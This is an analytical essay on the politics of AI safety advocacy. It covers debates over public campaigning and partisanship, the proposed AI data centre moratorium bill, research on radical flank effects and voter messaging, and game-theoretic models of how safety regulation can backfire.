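Leicht's main example of how attention affects policy is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the most prominent politicians on the American left, to stop the construction of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office in March 2026, presented the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Leicht thinks safety advocates helped to interest the two politicians in the subject and gave them some of their language. In his view, the advocates got in return "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". He says the bill has almost no chance of passing and that even its supporters defend it mainly as a way to send a message.

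The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* partly bears him out. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site of more than 20 megawatts with the high-powered server racks or liquid cooling that AI computing tends to need. Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
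- workers benefit from AI, with policies to prevent it from displacing them and to share the companies' wealth with the public;
- any data centre built afterwards creates union jobs, has the consent of the local community and takes no subsidy, and does not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change.

One of the new laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. The United States would stop exporting computing hardware for use in AI to other countries until they adopted comparable laws.

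Only the first condition deals directly with catastrophic risk. Even if Congress created an excellent system for approving AI models, the construction ban would remain until Congress had also dealt with wages, electricity bills and union jobs. Leicht predicted this sort of capture. The approval rule applies to products before their release, so a company could train a dangerous model in an existing data centre and use it internally without approval. Leicht had warned that strict rules would encourage this.

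The bill is less incoherent than he suggests, though. AI companies need ever more computing power, so a ban on new data centres would slow them down even if it did not stop training. Without the export ban, they could put the same chips in another country. The long list of conditions would not bind Congress, because any later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them. The list is better read as a statement of what the sponsors want in exchange for letting construction resume.

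Safety advocates also may not have caused much of this. Leicht himself thinks the anti-corporate left would have turned against AI without them, and that they mainly affected the timing and the early wording. If so, most of the bill's imprecision would have appeared anyway, and it is weak evidence that safety campaigns make policy worse. The advocates' influence is clearest in the bill's opening section, which quotes warnings from AI researchers and company leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

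The reception of the AI data center moratorium bill was closer to what Leicht expected. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), and the Democratic senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand China the lead in AI. In June, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), where her opening examples were surveillance by immigration agents and sexually explicit deepfakes.

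### Losing one of the parties

An issue can also become tied to one party because its advocates ally themselves with that party. Ngo argues in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026) that AI safety would be in a much better position if it had taken a more principled, truth-seeking approach ten years earlier. He thinks people in AI governance would then have been less likely to "throw in with the Democrats in a way that alienated ...", Trump's political movement. He gives no examples. He also had a stake in the argument, because he was writing to a research organisation that was withdrawing a job offer over his political statements, and he was trying to show that a right-winger on its staff would be an asset.

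Another advocate talked to Republican congressional staff in 2025 and found that they were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. The advocate thought the mistake had been to push for President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which only one party supported, and advised endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. That rule is easy to follow and does not require avoiding publicity.

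Ngo argues more generally that activist organisations often bring about the opposite of what they want, which he calls pessimization. A critical reply, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, attributes most such cases to the ordinary reasons projects fail. If activism tends by its nature to defeat itself, there should be less of it, but if activists merely make mistakes, they can learn to make fewer. In a later discussion Ngo came close to the second position, saying that some of the safety movement's actions had backfired and others had succeeded, and that their total value might depend mostly on what the movement learned from them.

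*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), a forum essay, argues that safety advocates should take political positions only where AI safety requires them, and should cultivate allies in both parties. It gives the example of an astronomer who announces that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would wonder how worried she really was. According to the essay, safety advocates who comment on immigration or the Middle East similarly lose the trust of people who disagree with them, and gain nothing for their cause.

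The essay uses climate change as a warning. Campaigners talked about protecting everyone's children, but the issue became partisan anyway. Fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing project, and activists made this easier by taking up many other left-wing causes. But if a rich industry can make even a universal message partisan, careful behaviour by AI safety advocates may only delay the same result. One of Ngo's readers predicted that AI safety would become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates did, because American parties divide over anything voters care about. If that is right, Leicht's advice to keep the issue quiet is more useful than Ngo's advice about which allies to choose.

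One reader of the asteroid essay objected to political neutrality, arguing that safety-minded people should have joined the left long ago. The reader thought they would then have been warier of the profit motive, and fewer of them would have gone to work for AI companies. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it a poor ally for people who think AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone.

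### Whether quiet bargaining can still work

Leicht wants advocates and companies to agree on frontier safety before it becomes a campaign issue, and suggests that both sides use their political money to steer politicians towards other subjects. One objection is that this is undemocratic. A reader who makes online videos about AI risk asked why a small group in San Francisco should decide who gets to discuss the greatest danger to other people's families. Leicht answered that he welcomed public engagement and opposed only strategic efforts to manufacture it. In *Seductive Salience* he adds that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can judge the result afterwards. He would give the representatives until at least the 2028 presidential election.

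Much ordinary lawmaking works this way, and few people think it illegitimate. But voters can judge only a record they hear about, and they are less likely to hear about it when money is spent to keep the subject out of campaigns. The answer also assumes that 2028 is soon enough. Leicht writes in *The Flood* (2026) that AI's takeoff, its period of very rapid improvement, is already happening. If he is right, companies and officials may make the most important decisions before voters have their say.

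People who fear AI may also act on that fear in other ways, including violence, if nobody organises them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people) appeared in 2026 after a violent attack that PauseAI condemned. The article suggests that such an attack was perhaps foreseeable, because a small technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. Leicht could reply that a protest movement would strengthen the association between AI safety and violence. It is hard to tell from a single attack who is right.

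Companies may also refuse to bargain. Leading the Future raised $125 million to oppose candidates of both parties who favour regulation, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry that helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024. Leicht grants that advocates who meet such opposition will naturally turn to the public. He warns the companies that if they refuse moderate rules now, they may gain a few months of freedom and then face much harsher rules written by populists.

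This threat works only if the public is angry and somebody is ready to organise it, so the quiet strategy depends on other people's activism. If every safety advocate took Leicht's advice, companies would have less reason to bargain with any of them.

Safety groups have also been an obstacle. In 2025, Leicht complained in *The Devil You Know* that both safety advocates and their opponents in the technology industry thought they could do without a deal. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a possible deal, a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to *The Flood*, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.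 Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not mention what the draft would do for safety.

Leicht blames this partly on the alliance that had defeated the ten-year freeze, which included unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. Most of them would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier AI. This is better evidence for his view than the Sanders bill, because here the habits of a public fight did obstruct a compromise on safety. He admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. The safety groups had also bet that better terms would come later, and so far they have been partly right. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force, but it contained no binding federal safety standards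 and had not become law by December 2026, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

It is too late to keep AI as a whole out of the news. By November 2025 politicians of both parties had won local votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on it, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. In *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, Cohen (2026) describes possible presidential candidates taking up the issue and argues that it could unite rural and urban voters. Data centres then became a major issue in the midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two weeks later a group of House Democrats and newly elected members called for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The environmental group Food & Water Watch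 hosted the event, where Representative Chellie Pingree spoke about energy prices, the power grid, and air and water pollution.

Frontier safety could still attract little public attention while voters argue about electricity bills. Few people have strong feelings about how a company should test a model for dangerous abilities, and a dispute over data centres may draw attention away from the subject. The moratorium bill makes it harder to keep the two issues separate, because it would make federal approval of AI models one of the conditions for resuming data centre construction. Politicians can also avoid the subject out of fear, in which case they will not negotiate about it either. In *The Flood*, Leicht reports that heavy spending by both sides had led party leaders in Congress to discourage members from taking positions on AI at all.

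*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted a brief opportunity for legislation right after the midterms, followed by chaos once the presidential primaries began. A law passed in that period would normally need the support of a Democratic Congress and Trump's signature. Since Trump wants to override state laws, the most likely deal would resemble the one safety groups turned down in June.

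## The case that fear of backfire is overstated

People who favour open campaigning think critics count the side effects of acting but not those of doing nothing. If safety advocates keep quiet, companies will still lobby, voters will still be angry about AI and the parties will still take positions on it. They also think earlier warnings of a backlash have a poor record, since officials who heard about the danger of extinction mostly took it better than expected.

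### What happens when advocates keep quiet

For years, researchers, executives and a few officials discussed AI safety mostly among themselves, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to superintelligence. Transformer, in its article on the movement's need for "normies", grants that the fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped inspire OpenAI. But it argues that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled the gap they left. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress is bound to deal with AI, and that the groups that organise will shape the result.

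If McCoy is right, critics blame safety laws for opposition that would exist even without those laws. AI companies also care about copyright, electricity and taxes, so they would have reasons to buy influence anyway. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the industry would spend $100 million on elections if nobody proposed safety rules and $140 million if somebody did. Only the extra $40 million would be an indirect effect of the proposal.

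Keeping an issue out of public debate also helps whoever already has access to officials. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite research that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public doesn't notice. They expect those decisions to favour faster development, given the strength of the technology lobby and the Trump administration's views. Leicht, who wants to bargain in private, is more hopeful about what safety experts can achieve that way.

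Without a law, companies set the standard themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major developers promised to write and publish their own safety frameworks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act later made safety plans compulsory, so legislators were partly writing the companies' existing practice into law. This may have helped legislators by giving them a workable model to copy. But the companies' choices in the years without legislation had already shaped what a reasonable law looked like.

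Advocates can lobby without disclosing the risks that worry them. *Best practices already exist*, an essay about advocacy in European and multilateral institutions, describes about ten civil society groups that privately believed AI could threaten humanity's existence but all signed a document that named no risk at all.

Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might have expected. The April 2026 attack that PauseAI condemned fits this view less well. Somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. If he is guilty, contact with a movement did not stop him, although a bigger movement with more achievable demands might have.

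### Warnings that officials would recoil

In the LessWrong post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Seehrich and Schmidt (2025) argue that people who dismiss political work on AI are badly calibrated, meaning their confidence does not match the results. They cite a campaign by the British group ControlAI, which sent unsolicited emails to members of both houses of Parliament. The group got 60 meetings, and 20 of the lawmakers signed a statement about taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously. AI safety people who heard about this were very surprised.

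One in three is a good result for a group without political connections, but Seehrich and Schmidt do not say how many lawmakers the group wrote to. Those who agreed to meet were probably more interested than the rest, and signing commits them to very little. A reader of the post noticed that people from other political circles would agree with everything at their own party and forget it at the next one. The campaign is good evidence that lawmakers will listen, but much weaker evidence that they will legislate.

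Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's research institute, thinks advocates themselves make the subject seem disreputable. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so anyone who mentions extinction as if it were shameful will get a worse reception. He describes a dinner where he urged the guests to tell an elected official their real fears. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might begin to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

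Soares also reports how people responded to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Few of the celebrities they wrote to replied. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private, and no member of Congress had yet been willing to endorse it publicly. The private praise fits the view that politicians are less shocked by the subject than advocates fear, but the lack of public endorsements suggests that they still see a risk in discussing it openly.

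Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The friend thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought the bill was already too mild. He pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who discussed AI regulation as a threat to competition in an ordinary industry. He argued that requesting annual reports made it hard to believe the sponsors expected everyone to die.

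Soares admits that the evidence did not favour either reading. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but noted that blunt talk working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023. Later events partly support the friend, since SB 53 required less than SB 1047 and became law. But nobody has tested Soares's alternative, a bill that openly treats AI as a threat to human survival and regulates it accordingly.

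Members of Congress have become more willing to discuss the subject. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal responded to Altman's warning about humanity's survival by turning to jobs. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a later hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. But Congress has still not passed a safety law, and this evidence doesn't answer Landau-Taylor's fear that officials would believe the warnings and want the technology for themselves.

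### Whether the parties would divide anyway

The reader who told Ngo that AI safety would become partisan by 2028 blamed the American political system. It has two big parties and no coalition governments, candidates must win a primary, and social issues matter more to voters than economic ones. On this view, safety advocates could not have prevented the split by choosing their allies more carefully, and their time was better spent on other work.

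This is a poor argument for campaigning, though, because if prominence causes division, a campaign that makes AI more prominent will cause division sooner. The reader thought advocates should delay AI's rise to prominence and meanwhile pass bills through the "Secret Congress", a nickname for the deals both parties make on subjects the public ignores.

The defence of campaigning also depends on AI becoming prominent at about the same time whatever advocates do, which is plausible. Data centres, fears about jobs and the companies' own election spending all attract attention, and advocates have little money or staff by comparison. *Best practices already exist* puts the advocacy field at about a hundredth of the size of the one that fought climate change. But a field too small to make AI partisan may also be too small to change the law. The essay answers that extra effort achieves more in a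 small field, but that would mean it could also do more harm.

Prominent issues do not always divide the parties. Trippenbach and colleagues say Democrats and Republicans share a concern for children's safety, and the Senate voted almost unanimously against the ten-year freeze after a very public fight. If the reader's theory is right, such agreement will not last. The 2028 election will be a better test of the theory than anything so far.

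### Whether radicals harm moderates

Leicht expects the public to blame moderate experts for the behaviour of campaigners. Researchers call this a negative radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme groups reduce support for its moderates. The effect can also be positive, if those groups make the moderates look more reasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers kept the moderate group's description the same but varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, for instance, the first group might want better farm conditions or an end to all use of animals, and it might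 hold peaceful marches or throw blood and entrails over meat trucks.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates in both experiments:

| Movement | Support for moderates after reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The moderates' gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each of the two experiments, which used different scales. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. The researchers found no change in support for the wider cause.

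The most useful result for AI is that radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates. PauseAI and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* make extreme demands, but through books, speeches and lawful protests. If the results carry over to AI, such advocacy should neither help nor harm the moderates much. That is reassuring about the kind of movement Leicht opposes, but less so about any group that turns to sabotage, which would itself lose support.

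However, the experiments do not test the most important part of Leicht's argument. Leicht doubts that the public can tell AI safety groups apart, but participants read that the two groups were separate organisations. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents might persuade people that radicals and moderates are the same, which could cancel or reverse the benefit. They also think their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about one group right after the other.

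A survey of a real campaign found a similar pattern. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The research group Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after, and 1,415 answered both times. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab's summary, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*.

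A United Nations climate conference held at the same time may have caused some of that rise. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Awareness was not associated with greater support for climate policies. There were signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming slightly more hostile and sympathisers slightly keener, but this pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers looked at changes over the two weeks. The survey later appeared in a scientific journal as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

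Other results are mixed. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave participants invented newspaper articles about peaceful, violent or mixed protests. In a British study of 485 people, a violent fringe increased support for the peaceful group. In an American study of 455, the main effect was that the violent group lost support relative to the peaceful one. They also review studies of real events that found harm. Green parties won fewer votes near places where environmentalists had committed sabotage, and a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement.

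In two experiments with 178 and 511 participants, Nylund and colleagues found that disruptive protests alienated people from the activists but not from the climate movement, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, distinguish four ways a protest can backfire. It can turn the public against the demand or the movement, and it can lead the government to adopt worse policy on the issue or to repress protest. They conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's plan for net zero emissions. Its effects on support for the climate movement and on repression were less clear.

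Just Stop Oil also had trouble controlling its message. It got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but newspapers wrote mostly about disorder and crime. The Daily Mail used "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles mentioning the group. An AI campaign that relied on disruption could expect similar coverage, and there would be fewer well-known moderate organisations to benefit from the contrast. Social Change Lab thought the positive effect probably works best in large movements whose factions are easy to distinguish.

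The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman, who makes online videos about AI risk, to lead its work with the public. It parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Simpson and colleagues think that moderates who openly separate themselves from radicals may benefit more from the contrast, so the centre's response was sensible. But the episode also shows how easily a moderate group can hire a radical.

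### What moves voters

Sherman had earlier asked Leicht whether he knew of any successful mass movement "without the 'mass' part". Sherman thinks politicians will do nothing without public pressure, and that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts. Many people are already unhappy about AI. An NBC News poll cited by Transformer found that voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a 2026 forum post, proposes using this dislike to elect a president, from either party, who shares the fear that AI could kill everyone.

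But people can dislike AI without voting on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI. When they weren't prompted about AI, however, people ranked it as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A politician who ignores such a concern may lose very few votes.

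To find out what might make people act, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Because people had to choose, they could not rate every message as important.

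Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last overall. Extinction ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. They concede that they have not tested these explanations for AI. The test also measured only which messages people preferred, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it would persuade. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

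The result leaves advocates with conflicting advice, because Soares wants them to talk plainly about extinction, while Trippenbach and colleagues tell them to start with something else. Trippenbach and colleagues also agree with Leicht that a popular movement devoted to catastrophic risk could be counterproductive. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, similarly argues that the field leads with its least effective message. The advice conflicts less if the best message depends on the audience. Soares's best evidence comes from security professionals and officials, who may have the time and background to follow a long argument, while the message test sampled the general public. An advocate could discuss extinction with a senator and jobs with the senator's voters. Anyone who does this will have to be open about it, or opponents will accuse them of hiding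 their real aims.

### Winning the wrong rules

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public campaigns about jobs and children will also reduce catastrophic risk, although these campaigns may win rules only on those issues. Public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government could then use the staff and institutions it had built for these measures against bigger dangers. They point to the precedent of environmental policy, which began as separate worries about issues such as air quality and wildlife and became a lasting programme.

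They admit that the process could stop at age limits or parental controls, and that companies could portray the campaign as a moral panic and organise against it. A regulator who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would also learn little about whether a model can help design a virus. Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that most regulation arising from broad public concern does little about the risks of the most advanced models. The groups that united against the freeze on state laws have little reason to support a rule on frontier models when a narrower rule would solve their own problem.

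McCoy answers that the causes belong together because lost jobs, surveillance and data centres all stem from the same problem, a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. This view could hold a coalition together, but it favours some remedies over others. For example, breaking up the biggest companies would reduce their power but might leave more developers racing each other with less money for safety. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI could reasonably oppose a breakup.

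Child safety groups had a good reason to object to Trahan and Obernolte's draft. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft's preemption clause could have overridden some state laws on child safety without an adequate federal replacement, and would have stopped states from strengthening their rules on frontier models. But the advertisements against Trahan also used the danger to children, one of the most effective themes in the message test, to oppose a bill that contained federal rules on frontier AI.

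## Whether rules can lower safety even when companies obey them

A safety law could backfire even if companies obey it and no hostile political party, super PAC or foreign rival is involved. Companies might respond by changing how they divide the work, how fast they move or which AI models they release. Formal models can show under which assumptions these changes reduce safety, but not how often that happens.

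### How a low standard can make a product less safe

Many AI products pass through two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as a firm that sells software to hospitals, adapts it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, work out what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. In their simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the other quantities are these:

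- β₀ is the safety of the model when the developer hands it over, and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. The specialist can add safety but cannot remove it.
- r is the revenue that each unit of final safety brings in.
- δ is the developer's share of the revenue. The specialist gets the rest.
- c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety for the developer and the specialist. The cost rises with the square of what each company adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last.
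- θ₀ and θ₁ are the legal minimums for the developer's model and the specialist's finished product.

The two companies' profits are then

Developer: U₀ = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: U₁ = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The game runs in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces the two minimums, with penalties so strict that nobody breaks them.
2. The companies bargain over δ. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues mostly fix δ in advance and use bargaining as a check.
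3. The developer chooses β₀ or drops out.
4. The specialist chooses β₁ or drops out. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.
5. The companies share the revenue.

By their definition, regulation backfires if some minimum above zero leads to a lower β₁ than no minimum. This is the same as a negative total effect when the policy's goal is the safety of the finished product.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without a law, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist and the developer each add 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

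Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and asks nothing of the developer. The product is already safer than that, so the law looks harmless. But it changes what the developer can get away with:

1. Before the law, a developer that spent nothing on safety would have paid for it. The specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's profit would have fallen to 0.125.
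2. After the law, the specialist cannot sell anything below 0.4. If it receives a model with no safety at all, it has to spend 0.16 to earn 0.2. That leaves a profit of 0.04, which is better than dropping out.
3. The developer can foresee this. If it spends nothing, it collects half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before.
4. So the developer stops investing in safety, the specialist does the legal minimum, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

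With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer doesn't cut back because it would lose too much revenue. Above 0.5, the law makes the product safer, although the developer still leaves most of the work to the specialist.

A high enough minimum for each company works much better:

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
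|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, safety doubles and both companies make more money. They could not have achieved this without a law. If the developer had raised its model to 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would have added its usual 0.25, made a profit of about 0.31 and left the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it does not invest. A law that binds both companies removes the temptation, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

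In the paper's own worked example of backfiring, the companies bargain over revenue and choose the split that gives them the largest total profit. Without the law, they would share equally and the product's safety would be 0.5. The law sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist. The developer then takes 87.75% of the revenue, each company adds 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit almost doubles, to about 0.37, while the specialist's falls to zero. The companies choose such a lopsided split because, under the law, the developer would do nothing if shares were equal, and it is expensive for one company to do all the work. When the specialist's share is small, the developer has to contribute or the specialist will drop out.

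The loss of safety in that example is only 2%. By the same formulas, this kind of bargaining also narrows the range of harmful minimums to between about 0.44 and 0.5. But it doesn't remove the problem, and minimums also backfired in simulations of two other standard ways of bargaining.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue and have costs of this form, some minimum safety requirement that applies only to the specialist will backfire. In a fuller version, where the companies also spend money on performance, they prove the same whenever the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a law. The harmful minimum lies just below the level of safety the market already provides. The proofs don't show that legislators are likely to choose it or that the damage would be large, and the researchers leave the size of the effect to future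 work.

### What the result depends on

The model's most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, companies would provide none without a law, so a legal minimum could not reduce safety. Customers probably do pay for a medical chatbot that gives correct advice. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. So the model fits everyday product safety better than the dangers that most people in this debate worry about.

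The specialist must also be able to supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. A hospital software firm can filter bad advice, but it probably cannot repair a model that hides its aims. If the regulator could measure that kind of danger, the specialist would drop out, and the developer would have to do the safety work itself to earn anything. If the regulator could measure only faults that specialists know how to fix, the finished product could pass every test and still be more dangerous than the equations predict. Laufer and colleagues also note that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, which their equations do not allow for.

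Finally, the analysis includes only one developer. If there were several, a specialist that received an unsafe model might buy from a competitor instead, which would discourage the developer from cutting back on safety. Laufer and colleagues list competition among their open questions.

This is a weak argument against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which place their duties on large developers, because in the model a minimum safety standard on the developer alone never backfires. The result does count against regulating the uses of AI lightly and leaving the underlying AI models alone, a proposal that seems moderate on the surface. It would also be a reason to worry about a federal override that removed duties from developers but kept weak ones for the businesses that use their models.

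### Races in which safety takes time

Developers may also cut corners on safety to get ahead of each other. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied this in a series of models, beginning with the one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Teams race in rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or ignore them and move s times as fast. A team that always ignores them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has won. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

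When the prize is close and large, two comparisons decide the outcome. If everybody is careful, two teams share the prize at normal speed. If everybody is careless, they share it s times as fast but keep it with a probability of only 1 − p. Careful development is therefore better for the teams as a group when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

But a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Because of this extra temptation, careful behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk is higher still:

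p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless teams move one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%, which gives three zones:

| Risk of a setback | What teams do without a rule | What is best for the teams as a group | A rule that requires precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Precautions | Changes little |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore them | Precautions | Helps |
| Below 33% | Ignore them | Speed | Costs more than it gains |

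The middle zone grows as more teams join, because at least one is then more likely to cut corners and win. But when the prize is far away and teams depend mainly on what they earn in each round, most are careful anyway. Under some conditions they are more careful than is best for the group, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring teams less.

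These papers warn that regulation can do harm by reducing the average payoff. In the low-risk zone, a rule slows useful innovation but also prevents some setbacks. In Hirschman's terms, this is a jeopardy argument, that greater safety means losing something else of value. The rule has not backfired in the sense of making the world more dangerous.

The thresholds also depend on whose harm the model counts. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk. The results for a short race still hold if the racers share the damage, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) defends a similar assumption, arguing that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That is plausible for a faulty product but much less so for an engineered pandemic. If the model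 counted harm to outsiders, precautions would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk, and rules would help in more cases.

A regulator would need to know which zone it was in, which nobody knows when a technology is new. Two later papers look for rules that work without this knowledge. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful teams that can slow down careless ones by giving up some of their own speed. This can make careful behaviour win throughout the middle zone, but it can also suppress useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Rewards that speed up careful teams avoid that problem.

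Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, instead let each team decide whether to pledge to be careful. If both teams pledge, a team that breaks its word is punished. A team that refuses to pledge can do as it likes, but its rival then feels free to race too. In the model, this produces more careful behaviour in the middle zone than punishment alone, without slowing teams down where speed is harmless. The pledge works because breaking it is punished, so whether the voluntary safety frameworks that developers promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 resemble the model depends on what happens to a company that abandons one.

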